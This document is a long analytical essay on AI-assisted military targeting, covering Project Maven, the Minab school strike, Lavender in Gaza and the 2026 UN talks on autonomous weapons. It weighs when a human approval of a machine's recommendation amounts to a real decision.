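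The Pentagon began a full investigation into the Iran school strike in March. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that officials intended to withhold the results until after the elections at the earliest, and they don't appear to have released them since. Most of what is known about the investigation comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg.

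The first failure was an outdated entry in the US targeting database, which still classified the school as a military site. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site and recorded them in 2019. The analyst used a tool that was not connected to the official database, so the remark never reached commanders. Others reviewed the building several times in later years, but nobody corrected the entry.

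The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on people typing in updates. Its replacement is years behind schedule. When the Pentagon set out in 2017 to update several thousand outdated targets in North Korea, the work took more than a year. Planners could not have updated the whole Iranian list in the last days before the war, but they could have rechecked the sites they meant to hit first.

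The age of the imagery is only a partial excuse. Targeting staff reportedly used pictures that were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. But commercial satellite pictures showed walls separating the school from the base by 2017, and a football pitch and playground markings by 2018. Unless the military's pictures were much worse than the commercial ones, they probably showed these features too, but someone still had to examine them and ask what the building was.

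The school was already wrongly labelled as a naval base in the records that staff fed into Maven, and the site was later among the targets recommended for the first day. Nothing published so far suggests that software misidentified the school from an image. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* stresses that the reporting does not show an AI system deciding by itself to attack a school. It is unclear how much Maven's ranking, rather than a planner's choice, moved the site up the list.

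AI seems to have contributed less directly. Officials told Bloomberg that some CENTCOM personnel had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true. People who believe a machine is checking the data have less reason to check it themselves, even if nobody designed the machine to do that. This resembles the errors of omission that automation bias produces.

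Target review was also hurried. The administration wanted an overwhelming first strike, which left less time to settle the target list. Staff had once spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets and assessing how they served an operation's aims, but much of that work now took several minutes in Maven. US doctrine also provides for optional "target vetting", in which officials re-examine the intelligence behind a target and any new imagery. One former senior official called skipping it before the first day of a campaign "unthinkable". CENTCOM did vet targets before the campaign, so the school was either not vetted or was vetted and left on the list.

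The Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm could have provided another check, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of them, and CENTCOM's had shrunk from ten people to one. No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were not compulsory but had become routine. If a reviewer needed 30 minutes to compare a site with recent pictures and public maps, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or a little over six working days for ten people and about three months for one. A real review might take longer, and the officials couldn't say whether one would have saved the school.

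The school was a fixed target and the attackers chose the date, so the deadline came from their own plan. More time alone might not have been enough, since earlier reviewers had no such deadline and still didn't correct the database entry. But the deadline made the incorrect entry more dangerous, because a rushed reviewer is more likely to rely on the database.

Lawfare blames the Pentagon's flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not AI was part of it. The error did originate in that process, and it would have endangered the school even in a campaign planned without computers. But Lawfare understates the effect of speed. A slower campaign would have given people more chances to notice the error, and might never have reached that site. United Nations investigators, applying a legal standard, concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

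Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. The software is checking records that people made, which is the reverse of the usual arrangement. This may be one of the more promising uses of AI in targeting, since comparing thousands of old entries with new images is tedious for people, and a false alarm wastes only a few minutes. But it would also give staff another reason to assume that a target has already been checked.

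### A vehicle that people had missed

Software can also lead to an attack by detecting something that is really there. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, a village in north-western Syria. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports, drawing on Manson's book, that Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that people had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack.

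The survivor, Barakat, said the vehicle was carrying three farm labourers home from an olive press. Helicopter fire killed his two friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and has never released the results of a second review it opened after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR.

If Barakat's account is right, the classifier worked as its developers intended and correctly detected a vehicle. An ordinary accuracy test would count this detection as a success, even though a label such as "vehicle" doesn't show whether the people inside were a threat.

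The case suggests that better detection may not always protect civilians. It helps if it reveals a family near a target, and a member of the Maven team argued that the programme could have prevented the 2021 Kabul drone strike, which killed ten civilians and did not involve Maven. But each extra detection also gives people another object to judge, sometimes during a raid. The public record doesn't show what the commander at Barisha saw, how long the decision took or whether anyone considered that the vehicle might be passing by.

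### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Individual cases can't show whether AI makes attacks more or less harmful overall. Airwars, which records civilian casualties, has tried to find out by comparing US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the figures.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
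|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths rose more than threefold while the number of strikes rose 2.4-fold, so most of the increase came with the larger number of strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but this is weak evidence that the underlying risk changed. If each strike is treated as independent, a gap of roughly this size would arise by chance more than one time in five even with no change in risk.

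Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. His administration relaxed the requirement for near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and it let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Either change could also have raised both the number of attacks and the harm from each.

According to Kraus, special forces in Somalia disconnected the software at first, so Maven may have influenced few strikes or none for some of the two years after it arrived. The Airwars comparison can't show that Maven caused the rise, and Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed. The Somali figures support his narrower claim that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm, but they can't rule out that it would have done so under the old rules.

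A better test would compare strikes in which Maven contributed with similar strikes in which it didn't. Shabibi (2026) says in *Maven's dawn*, the Airwars version of the article, that the number of strikes aided by Maven's algorithms in Iraq and Syria remains classified. Without a list of the strikes that used AI, nobody outside the military can make that comparison.

### Lavender and the 20-second review

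The best-known figure for how long people spend on a machine's recommendation is about 20 seconds, from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and its partner Local Call reported on a system called Lavender, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. One officer described spending about that long on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war, and that the army knew it was wrong about 10 per cent of the time.

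On those figures, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked. Checking that a target was a man could catch only some of these errors. It would reveal that a militant's phone had passed to his sister, but not to his brother. However carefully the operator carried out this check, it would miss most of the wrongly marked men.

The Israeli military denied the central claims. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant, and it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the legal requirements.

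Later reporting does not fully support either account. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that the rules had originally required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, and that the army reduced this to one at the start of the war. It also reported that poorly trained soldiers sometimes attacked without any such confirmation. If the report is correct, Lavender did make predictions about people, contrary to the official denial. But a rule requiring even one independent piece of intelligence suggests that, at least in some places, the procedure involved more than a 20-second look. Practice may have varied between units and over time.

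The 20-second figure is therefore good evidence of what some officers said they did, but it does not reliably establish an average review time. It is also hard to compare with the 17 seconds calculated for Maven, which assumes a single person approving 5,000 targets. In Gaza, the shortage of time again resulted mostly from policy. Reviewing 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Ten minutes each would take nearly 6,200 hours, which 50 analysts could finish in about 16 eight-hour shifts.

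### What the public cannot see

Secrecy makes it difficult to establish even basic facts about these systems. After the United States bombed sites in Iraq in February 2024, CENTCOM's chief technology officer said that machine-learning algorithms had helped identify the targets. According to Airwars, this was the first time the US military had publicly said so about individual strikes. The Pentagon later admitted that the strikes had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) reports that CENTCOM nevertheless answered that it "did not know" when later asked about AI's role. Either its staff kept no record of what the software contributed to each strike, or the people who replied couldn't find it or wouldn't share it.

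Kraus notes that Project Maven's budget is classified and that the programme has for years been exempt from reporters' Freedom of Information Act requests. Outsiders don't know how accurate its current models are in a given place, how many people review a target, how long they take or what they see on the screen. Much of the public information comes from one reporter's interviews, company demonstrations and anonymous officials, and these sources may have reasons to emphasise some facts over others.

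The most important missing figures are how often operators reject the software's recommendations and how often they are right to do so. The rejection rate alone would not show how well they catch errors. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, two groups of operators could each reject 50, a rate of 5 per cent, but one might reject exactly the wrong ones while the other, rejecting at random, would probably catch only two or three errors and discard 47 or 48 good targets.

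Maven already carries requests and approvals in digital form, so a military could fairly easily log each rejection. To tell these two cases apart, it would also have to find out what each object was. A strike can destroy the evidence, but rejected targets are usually still standing, so a later satellite picture or another source may show what they were.

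## When approval counts as a decision

Governments, lawyers and philosophers disagree about what a decision to use force requires, so even a complete log of who approved or rejected each target wouldn't establish whether that person decided anything. A quick confirmation is enough under some of their standards but not under others. Under at least one, a person can have control without approving individual targets at all.

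### The rival standards

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, began promoting the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Richard Moyes of Article 36 wrote in a 2016 briefing paper, *Key elements of meaningful human control*, that someone who presses a fire button on a computer's prompt, without understanding the situation, has no real control. He wrote that control requires predictable and transparent technology, accurate information about the weapon and where it will be used, a chance to judge and intervene in time, and someone who answers for the result. He didn't specify how much of each is enough, so two people can accept the list and still disagree about whether ten seconds is "in time". Article 36's *Comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) adds that states must not permit any weapon, or any practice in the use of force, that lacks such control.

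The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it. Under the "tracing" condition, the outcome must be traceable to at least one person who understood what the system could do and their own responsibility for it.

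Neither condition requires a person to confirm the target. An automatic gun that fires only at very fast objects heading for the ship might meet both, if the officer who switched it on knew its limits. The Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado had a crew to confirm the target, but it failed the tracking condition because the software's broad criteria for identifying missiles didn't match the commanders' aim of stopping Iraqi missiles.

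Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, instead judges how tasks are arranged. His *Staying in the loop* (2016) distinguishes five levels of human supervision, roughly as follows.

| Level | Arrangement | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | Software lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
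| 3 | Software selects a target and a person approves it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Software selects a target and a person has a short time to veto it | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks without a person | Unacceptable |

Sharkey rejects the third level mainly because of automation bias, so semi-automatic engagement would fail his standard no matter how good the crew was. That seems too strict. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians did, so the danger depends on who is approving and under what conditions. The second and third levels are also hard to separate, because a list with one entry is just a recommendation.

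The US rule is much looser. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. American officials told the UN talks in 2018 that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that judgement doesn't require manual control. Some flexibility is sensible for a rule that covers both missile defences and drones. But Jacqueline Viteznik, whose ARI article proposes a five-second minimum, objects that an operator can comply by authorising a recommendation they have only scanned. Unless someone states the appropriate level for a particular weapon, it is hard to see how anyone could fail to comply.

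The law of war applies whichever phrase governments prefer. The principle of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target isn't civilian, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. The United States hasn't joined the protocol but accepts the basic duties of distinction and precaution. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so a crew with six seconds to decide is required to do far less checking than a planner with six months.

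These duties protect civilians, but a person might reasonably refuse to approve an attack that meets them. The rule of distinction, for example, doesn't forbid shooting down a friendly fighter by mistake. An attack can also be lawful but unwise. An article in War on the Rocks explains that in British targeting, a legal adviser advises on whether the military could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser on whether it should. In its example, intelligence staff have correctly identified an enemy commander and civilian harm would be within legal limits, but he is in secret talks about a ceasefire. An officer who only confirmed his identity would not have considered those talks, which might be the most important reason not to strike.

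### What governments agreed in 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reports that the treaty's 128 parties agreed on the basic elements of possible rules on 4 September 2026. An earlier draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The adopted text refers to "control and human judgment".

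Delegates cared about the order of the words. In the debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel's delegate said that the old phrase led readers to expect human control to continue while the weapon was operating. Israel wanted to include judgement exercised through the weapon's design, its settings and the decision to activate it. Bangladesh's delegate worried instead that allowing "indirect" control would make human involvement merely procedural. Türkiye later said, in another United Nations transcript, that the new phrase creates no legal standard beyond existing law.

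The adopted text affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. But Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text, which no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Those are the properties an approver most needs to know about. An officer who doesn't know how often a score of 0.94 is right can't judge how much checking the label deserves. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) had also asked for an explicit ban on weapons that inherently lack meaningful control, because the draft required states to ensure control but didn't prohibit weapons without it.

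A confirmation step may also determine whether the rules apply to a weapon. The 2025 draft covered weapons that identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator". If pressing "approve" counts as intervention, a manufacturer could take a weapon outside the rules by adding an approval button. Article 36 had supported earlier wording that covered weapons needing only "nominal human input" after activation, but the 2025 definition omitted that wording.

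The chair of the September talks partly closed this gap. According to the same United Nations transcript, he recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do. On that reading, a ship's defences that can fire automatically would be covered even while an officer confirms each shot. A weapon that can't fire without someone pressing the button might still not be covered. Software like Maven, which recommends targets to people and isn't itself a weapon, probably wouldn't be either.

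On 21 November, after a week of talks in Geneva, governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). They left open whether it will be binding. Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the United States had proposed five years of discussion on optional guidelines. Russia's delegate had told a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that each state should choose its own forms of control. But a month before the Geneva agreement, 163 states had called for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). So for at least the next two years, each military will largely decide for itself what a proper approval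 involves.

### Why confirming may not be deciding

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) that air defence has already lowered the standard of human control, though no government openly chose this. As armies and navies automated more of the work, operators went from carrying out the process to supervising it. They kept the final say but often lacked an understanding of how the system reached its answer, a good picture of the situation, and the time and confidence to question a recommendation. Bode and Watts worry that this arrangement will spread to other weapons because people have grown used to it.

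Their evidence includes the Patriot shootdowns, which fit the argument well, and the USS Vincennes incident, which fits less well because the crew disregarded correct data from the ship's system. But their main point doesn't depend on operators trusting machines too much, because an operator who rejects a label with no basis for doing so isn't exercising much judgement either.

Trained people may follow a machine's recommendation even when they can see evidence against it. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which pilots dealt with a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly recommended shutting down the engine that wasn't burning. The pilots had the authority to refuse, and other cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist, but 75 per cent of those using it shut down that engine. Among pilots using a traditional checklist, 25 per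 cent made the same mistake.

Witnesses raised similar concerns in Washington on 16 September 2026, at a hearing of the House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission. They said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). The hearing covered decision support systems as well as autonomous weapons, according to the commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). This was useful because the UN text probably leaves out decision support systems. However, all five listed witnesses came from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon or the companies that build the software, who could have been asked how long approvers take and how often they refuse.

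If confirming isn't deciding, it also matters who is to blame for a mistake. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that people can be meaningfully responsible only if they have meaningful control. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, insists that the commander remains responsible in any case. The two positions are compatible if the commander is at fault for using a weapon, or setting a pace, that nobody could control. An operator with two seconds to respond shouldn't be blamed for a pace that someone else set. Jovchevski and colleagues take a similar view of Lavender. They classify the deaths it led to as wrongful use or misuse of the system, rather than automation bias, to the extent that Israeli analysts had no reasonable chance to verify its targets.

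### Control before the label appears

Many military lawyers and officers would reply that these critics are looking at the wrong moment. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, draws on training courses, exercises and conversations with more than 50 practitioners to argue that people exercise control throughout the targeting process. In a NATO campaign, member governments first set political objectives and approve broad sets of targets. The commander turns these into military tasks and restrictions, including limits on harm to civilians. Staff then analyse, vet, validate, nominate and prioritise individual targets before anyone matches a target with a weapon. Ekelhof cites one estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting.

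On this view, the officer who finally approves a strike is completing a decision that many people have already shaped. A quick approval could be reasonable if those people did their work well. Software might even increase human control by giving planners a better picture of the area, but Ekelhof warns that careless use could cause an unacceptable loss of control. The article also quotes a similar warning from US Air Force doctrine that staff absorbed in the daily routine can slip into "blind target servicing".

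Earlier control works well for general questions, such as whether to attack bridges or how much risk to civilians to accept. It is much worse at catching a mistake about one object. A rule allowing a battery to fire at anti-radiation missiles was sensible, but it couldn't protect a Tornado that the software had labelled as one. At Minab, the error entered during planning. A planner can approve a class of targets without looking at any target in it, so someone or something still has to establish that each target belongs to the class.

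The ICRC's answer is to restrict the classes of target. It told the September talks that the law doesn't necessarily require direct human control over a weapon, only control over its effects in a particular attack. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes limiting autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. A civilian bus is a legitimate target while it carries troops, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon arrives. A tank is much less likely to change status. The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons that target people, partly because it doubts they could reliably spare fighters who are wounded or surrendering.

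Control in advance is therefore easiest in air defence against missiles, since the targets are military by nature. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that there is a serious case for military autonomy but warns against extending that case from air defence to cities and ground combat. An officer can name a class such as "vehicle" in advance, but as the attack at Barisha suggests, not everything in that class is a lawful target.

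### When a human check costs lives

Another reply to the critics is that insisting on a human decision can kill people. In an invented example, a ship has a 2 per cent chance of facing a missile attack during each watch, and a hit kills 30 sailors on average. The ship stops 90 per cent of missiles if it fires automatically and 70 per cent if it waits for approval. Waiting therefore causes an average of 0.02 × 0.2 × 30 = 0.12 more deaths per watch.

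The step also saves lives. Suppose 200 aircraft that aren't hostile pass during the watch, each carrying two people, and the software mistakes a proportion p of them for missiles. If the officer would stop 80 per cent of those mistaken engagements, the step saves 200 × 0.8 × 2 × p = 320p lives. It saves as many lives as it loses when p is about one in 2,700. If the aircraft are airliners carrying 150 people each, the figure is one in 200,000. Automatic fire could therefore be safer in the open ocean but far more dangerous beside a civilian air corridor, even with the same software and crew.

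Some people would reject this way of choosing. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told Alabama Public Radio that letting an algorithm determine life-and-death decisions is a moral red line, and that better technology can't fix the problem. Anyone who holds that view without exception has to accept that more sailors or bystanders may die as a result. The objection is weaker when the target is an incoming missile, because no algorithm is choosing a person to kill. It is stronger for a crewed aircraft and strongest for an individual on a target list.

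The argument for removing the person because the machine is more accurate is also much weaker for planned attacks than for missile defence. A confirmation step does harm when the person wrongly rejects a real target. On a ship under attack, that mistake may kill the crew within seconds. If the person wrongly rejects a depot on a list of 1,000 targets, the attacker can usually look at it again the next day, although some targets are more urgent, such as a launcher that will fire again within the hour.

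### Four tests for an approval

The standards differ in many ways, but they suggest several ways an approval can fall short of a decision. Moyes's demand for timely judgement implies that the approver needs enough time to answer the question put to them. The duty to verify a target implies that they also need information independent of the machine's output. A confidence score isn't independent, and neither are a track's speed and height if the classifier has already used them.

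Approvers must also be free to refuse without penalty. A reprimand is an obvious penalty, but an officer in a hurry may also be discouraged from refusing if it takes a written explanation while approving takes one click. Finally, a refusal has to change the outcome. If a rejected target returns to the queue an hour later and a colleague approves it with no new evidence, the refusal only delayed the attack.

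| Test | Ship's air-defence officer | Targeting officer with a queue | Commander presetting automatic fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough time | About 35 seconds for one slow missile, under 2 for a fast one | 45 seconds at 80 targets an hour | Usually hours |
| Independent information | IFF, flight schedules and other ships, if the links work | Recent images or a second source, if the officer opens them | Test results and expected traffic, but nothing about the individual target |
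| Freedom to refuse | Formal, though a wrong refusal may lose the ship | Depends on pressure to keep up the pace | Good, unless superiors ordered the setting |
| Refusal changes the outcome | Yes, in semi-automatic mode | Yes, unless the target comes back | Yes, for every engagement in the period |

The air-defence officer can make a real decision about a single slow missile if the equipment works. On USS Gettysburg it didn't, and the people on watch didn't know. The design provided for independent information, but the crew didn't have it that night, so a military would have to apply the tests to working conditions as well as to the design. Against the fast missile, the officer always fails the first test. It would be more honest to treat that engagement as automatic and ask whether the person who chose the mode was right to choose it.

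Whether a targeting officer's approval counts as a decision to attack depends on what they are approving. Forty-five seconds may be plenty to confirm that an infrared image shows a tank, but it is far too short to find out whether a building on an old list has become a school. An officer who confirms only that a label is correct has not decided that the attack should go ahead.

The commander decides more than the phrase "human out of the loop" suggests, but decides on a policy rather than a target. Choosing that policy can be a real decision if the commander knows how often the software makes mistakes and what traffic to expect, and reconsiders when either changes. According to Scharre, the commander in the second Patriot shootdown of 2003 meant only to prepare the launchers and never decided to fire.

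Passing all four tests shows that someone is deciding, but they may still decide badly. Even with ample time and complete freedom, a person may overturn more correct labels than wrong ones. A rushed approver, meanwhile, may occasionally notice a blatant error. That is a reason to keep the check, but it does little to justify calling it human control.

### How well the proposed remedies would work

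ARI's five-second minimum addresses the first test, though research on drivers suggests that people often need longer to take in a new scene. Viteznik presents five seconds as a minimum that commanders could extend when civilians are nearby or a target is ambiguous. For an upper limit, she cites research in which delays of roughly ten seconds in position updates made combat identification significantly worse. But those delays left people with old data. A crew that waits ten seconds while fresh data keeps arriving may well identify the target better.

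The exemptions are a bigger weakness. Viteznik would exclude vehicle defences, anti-mortar systems and "other inbound intercepts". The crews that shot at the Tornado and the Super Hornets thought they were intercepting inbound missiles. An exemption for missile intercepts would therefore apply in the very cases where someone has mistaken an aircraft for a missile. Viteznik concedes that five seconds alone wouldn't have fixed the Tornado case. She puts that case at under ten seconds, whereas the British inquiry found a minute.

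The rule would hardly matter for a targeting queue. The five seconds run from the machine's recommendation to the engagement, so a target that has waited an hour in the queue meets the requirement before anyone looks at it. Commanders could also obtain waivers, and would probably want them most in the opening days of a war. The proposal does little for the cases that have caused the most deaths, but it might help with fast semi-automatic weapons aimed at vehicles or people, where it would at least stop designers from offering a one-second approval.

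The evidence is better for making people judge before they see the machine's answer. Human committees caught more of a model's errors when they couldn't see its answers, although most participants in the drone experiment gave in to the robot even after answering first. The queue would also have to include objects that the software hadn't flagged, because an operator who sees only flagged objects already knows the software's answer.

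Software can also prompt approvers to question a recommendation. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss "reflection machines", which prompt users to reconsider their reasons, and "defeaters", which draw attention to grounds for doubting the recommendation. The War on the Rocks article proposes a second AI that continuously generates legal, ethical and strategic objections to each target. This could help approvers who have minutes to spare, though reading the objections may use up the time that the first system saved. A second AI may also make the same mistakes as the first, as the high correlation between two models' errors suggests. It would be more useful if it used different data, such as recent satellite pictures.

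Commanders could also plant known errors in ordinary shifts, not just in exercises. Airport security software already does something similar by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags. This probably also keeps people alert. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching for objects in simulated luggage missed 30 per cent of them when one image in 100 contained one, but 7 per cent when half of the images did.

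Suppose an officer reviews 80 targets an hour and one in 50 is a planted error. The officer would see about 13 planted errors in an eight-hour shift, so it would take roughly eight shifts to collect the 100 needed for a decent estimate of the share the officer catches. An approved fake could lead to a real attack, so the software would have to withdraw it before it reached anyone who could fire. That is manageable in a targeting queue, but planting errors in a ship's live air picture would be reckless, and crews there would need simulated exercises instead.

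Override rates are easy to collect from logs. They don't show whether the rejections were right, but a very low rate can show that approvers are missing errors. If a system is known to be wrong about 10 per cent of the time and approvers reject only 2 per cent of its recommendations, they can't have caught more than a fifth of the errors. Setting a target for the rate would be harmful, because an officer could meet it by rejecting recommendations at random.

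A cap on targets per approver has little experimental evidence behind it, but it addresses the simplest cause of empty approvals, which is too little time per target. At 30 targets an hour, or two minutes each, an approver could cover 240 in an eight-hour shift, so approving 5,000 targets a day would take about 21 shifts. Even a military under time pressure could probably find that many qualified people. The cap would have to account for all of an approver's work, or commanders could add other duties that reduce the time for each target. It would also have to vary with the kind of target, since two minutes is more than enough for a tank in the desert but far too short for a building that nobody has re-examined in seven years.
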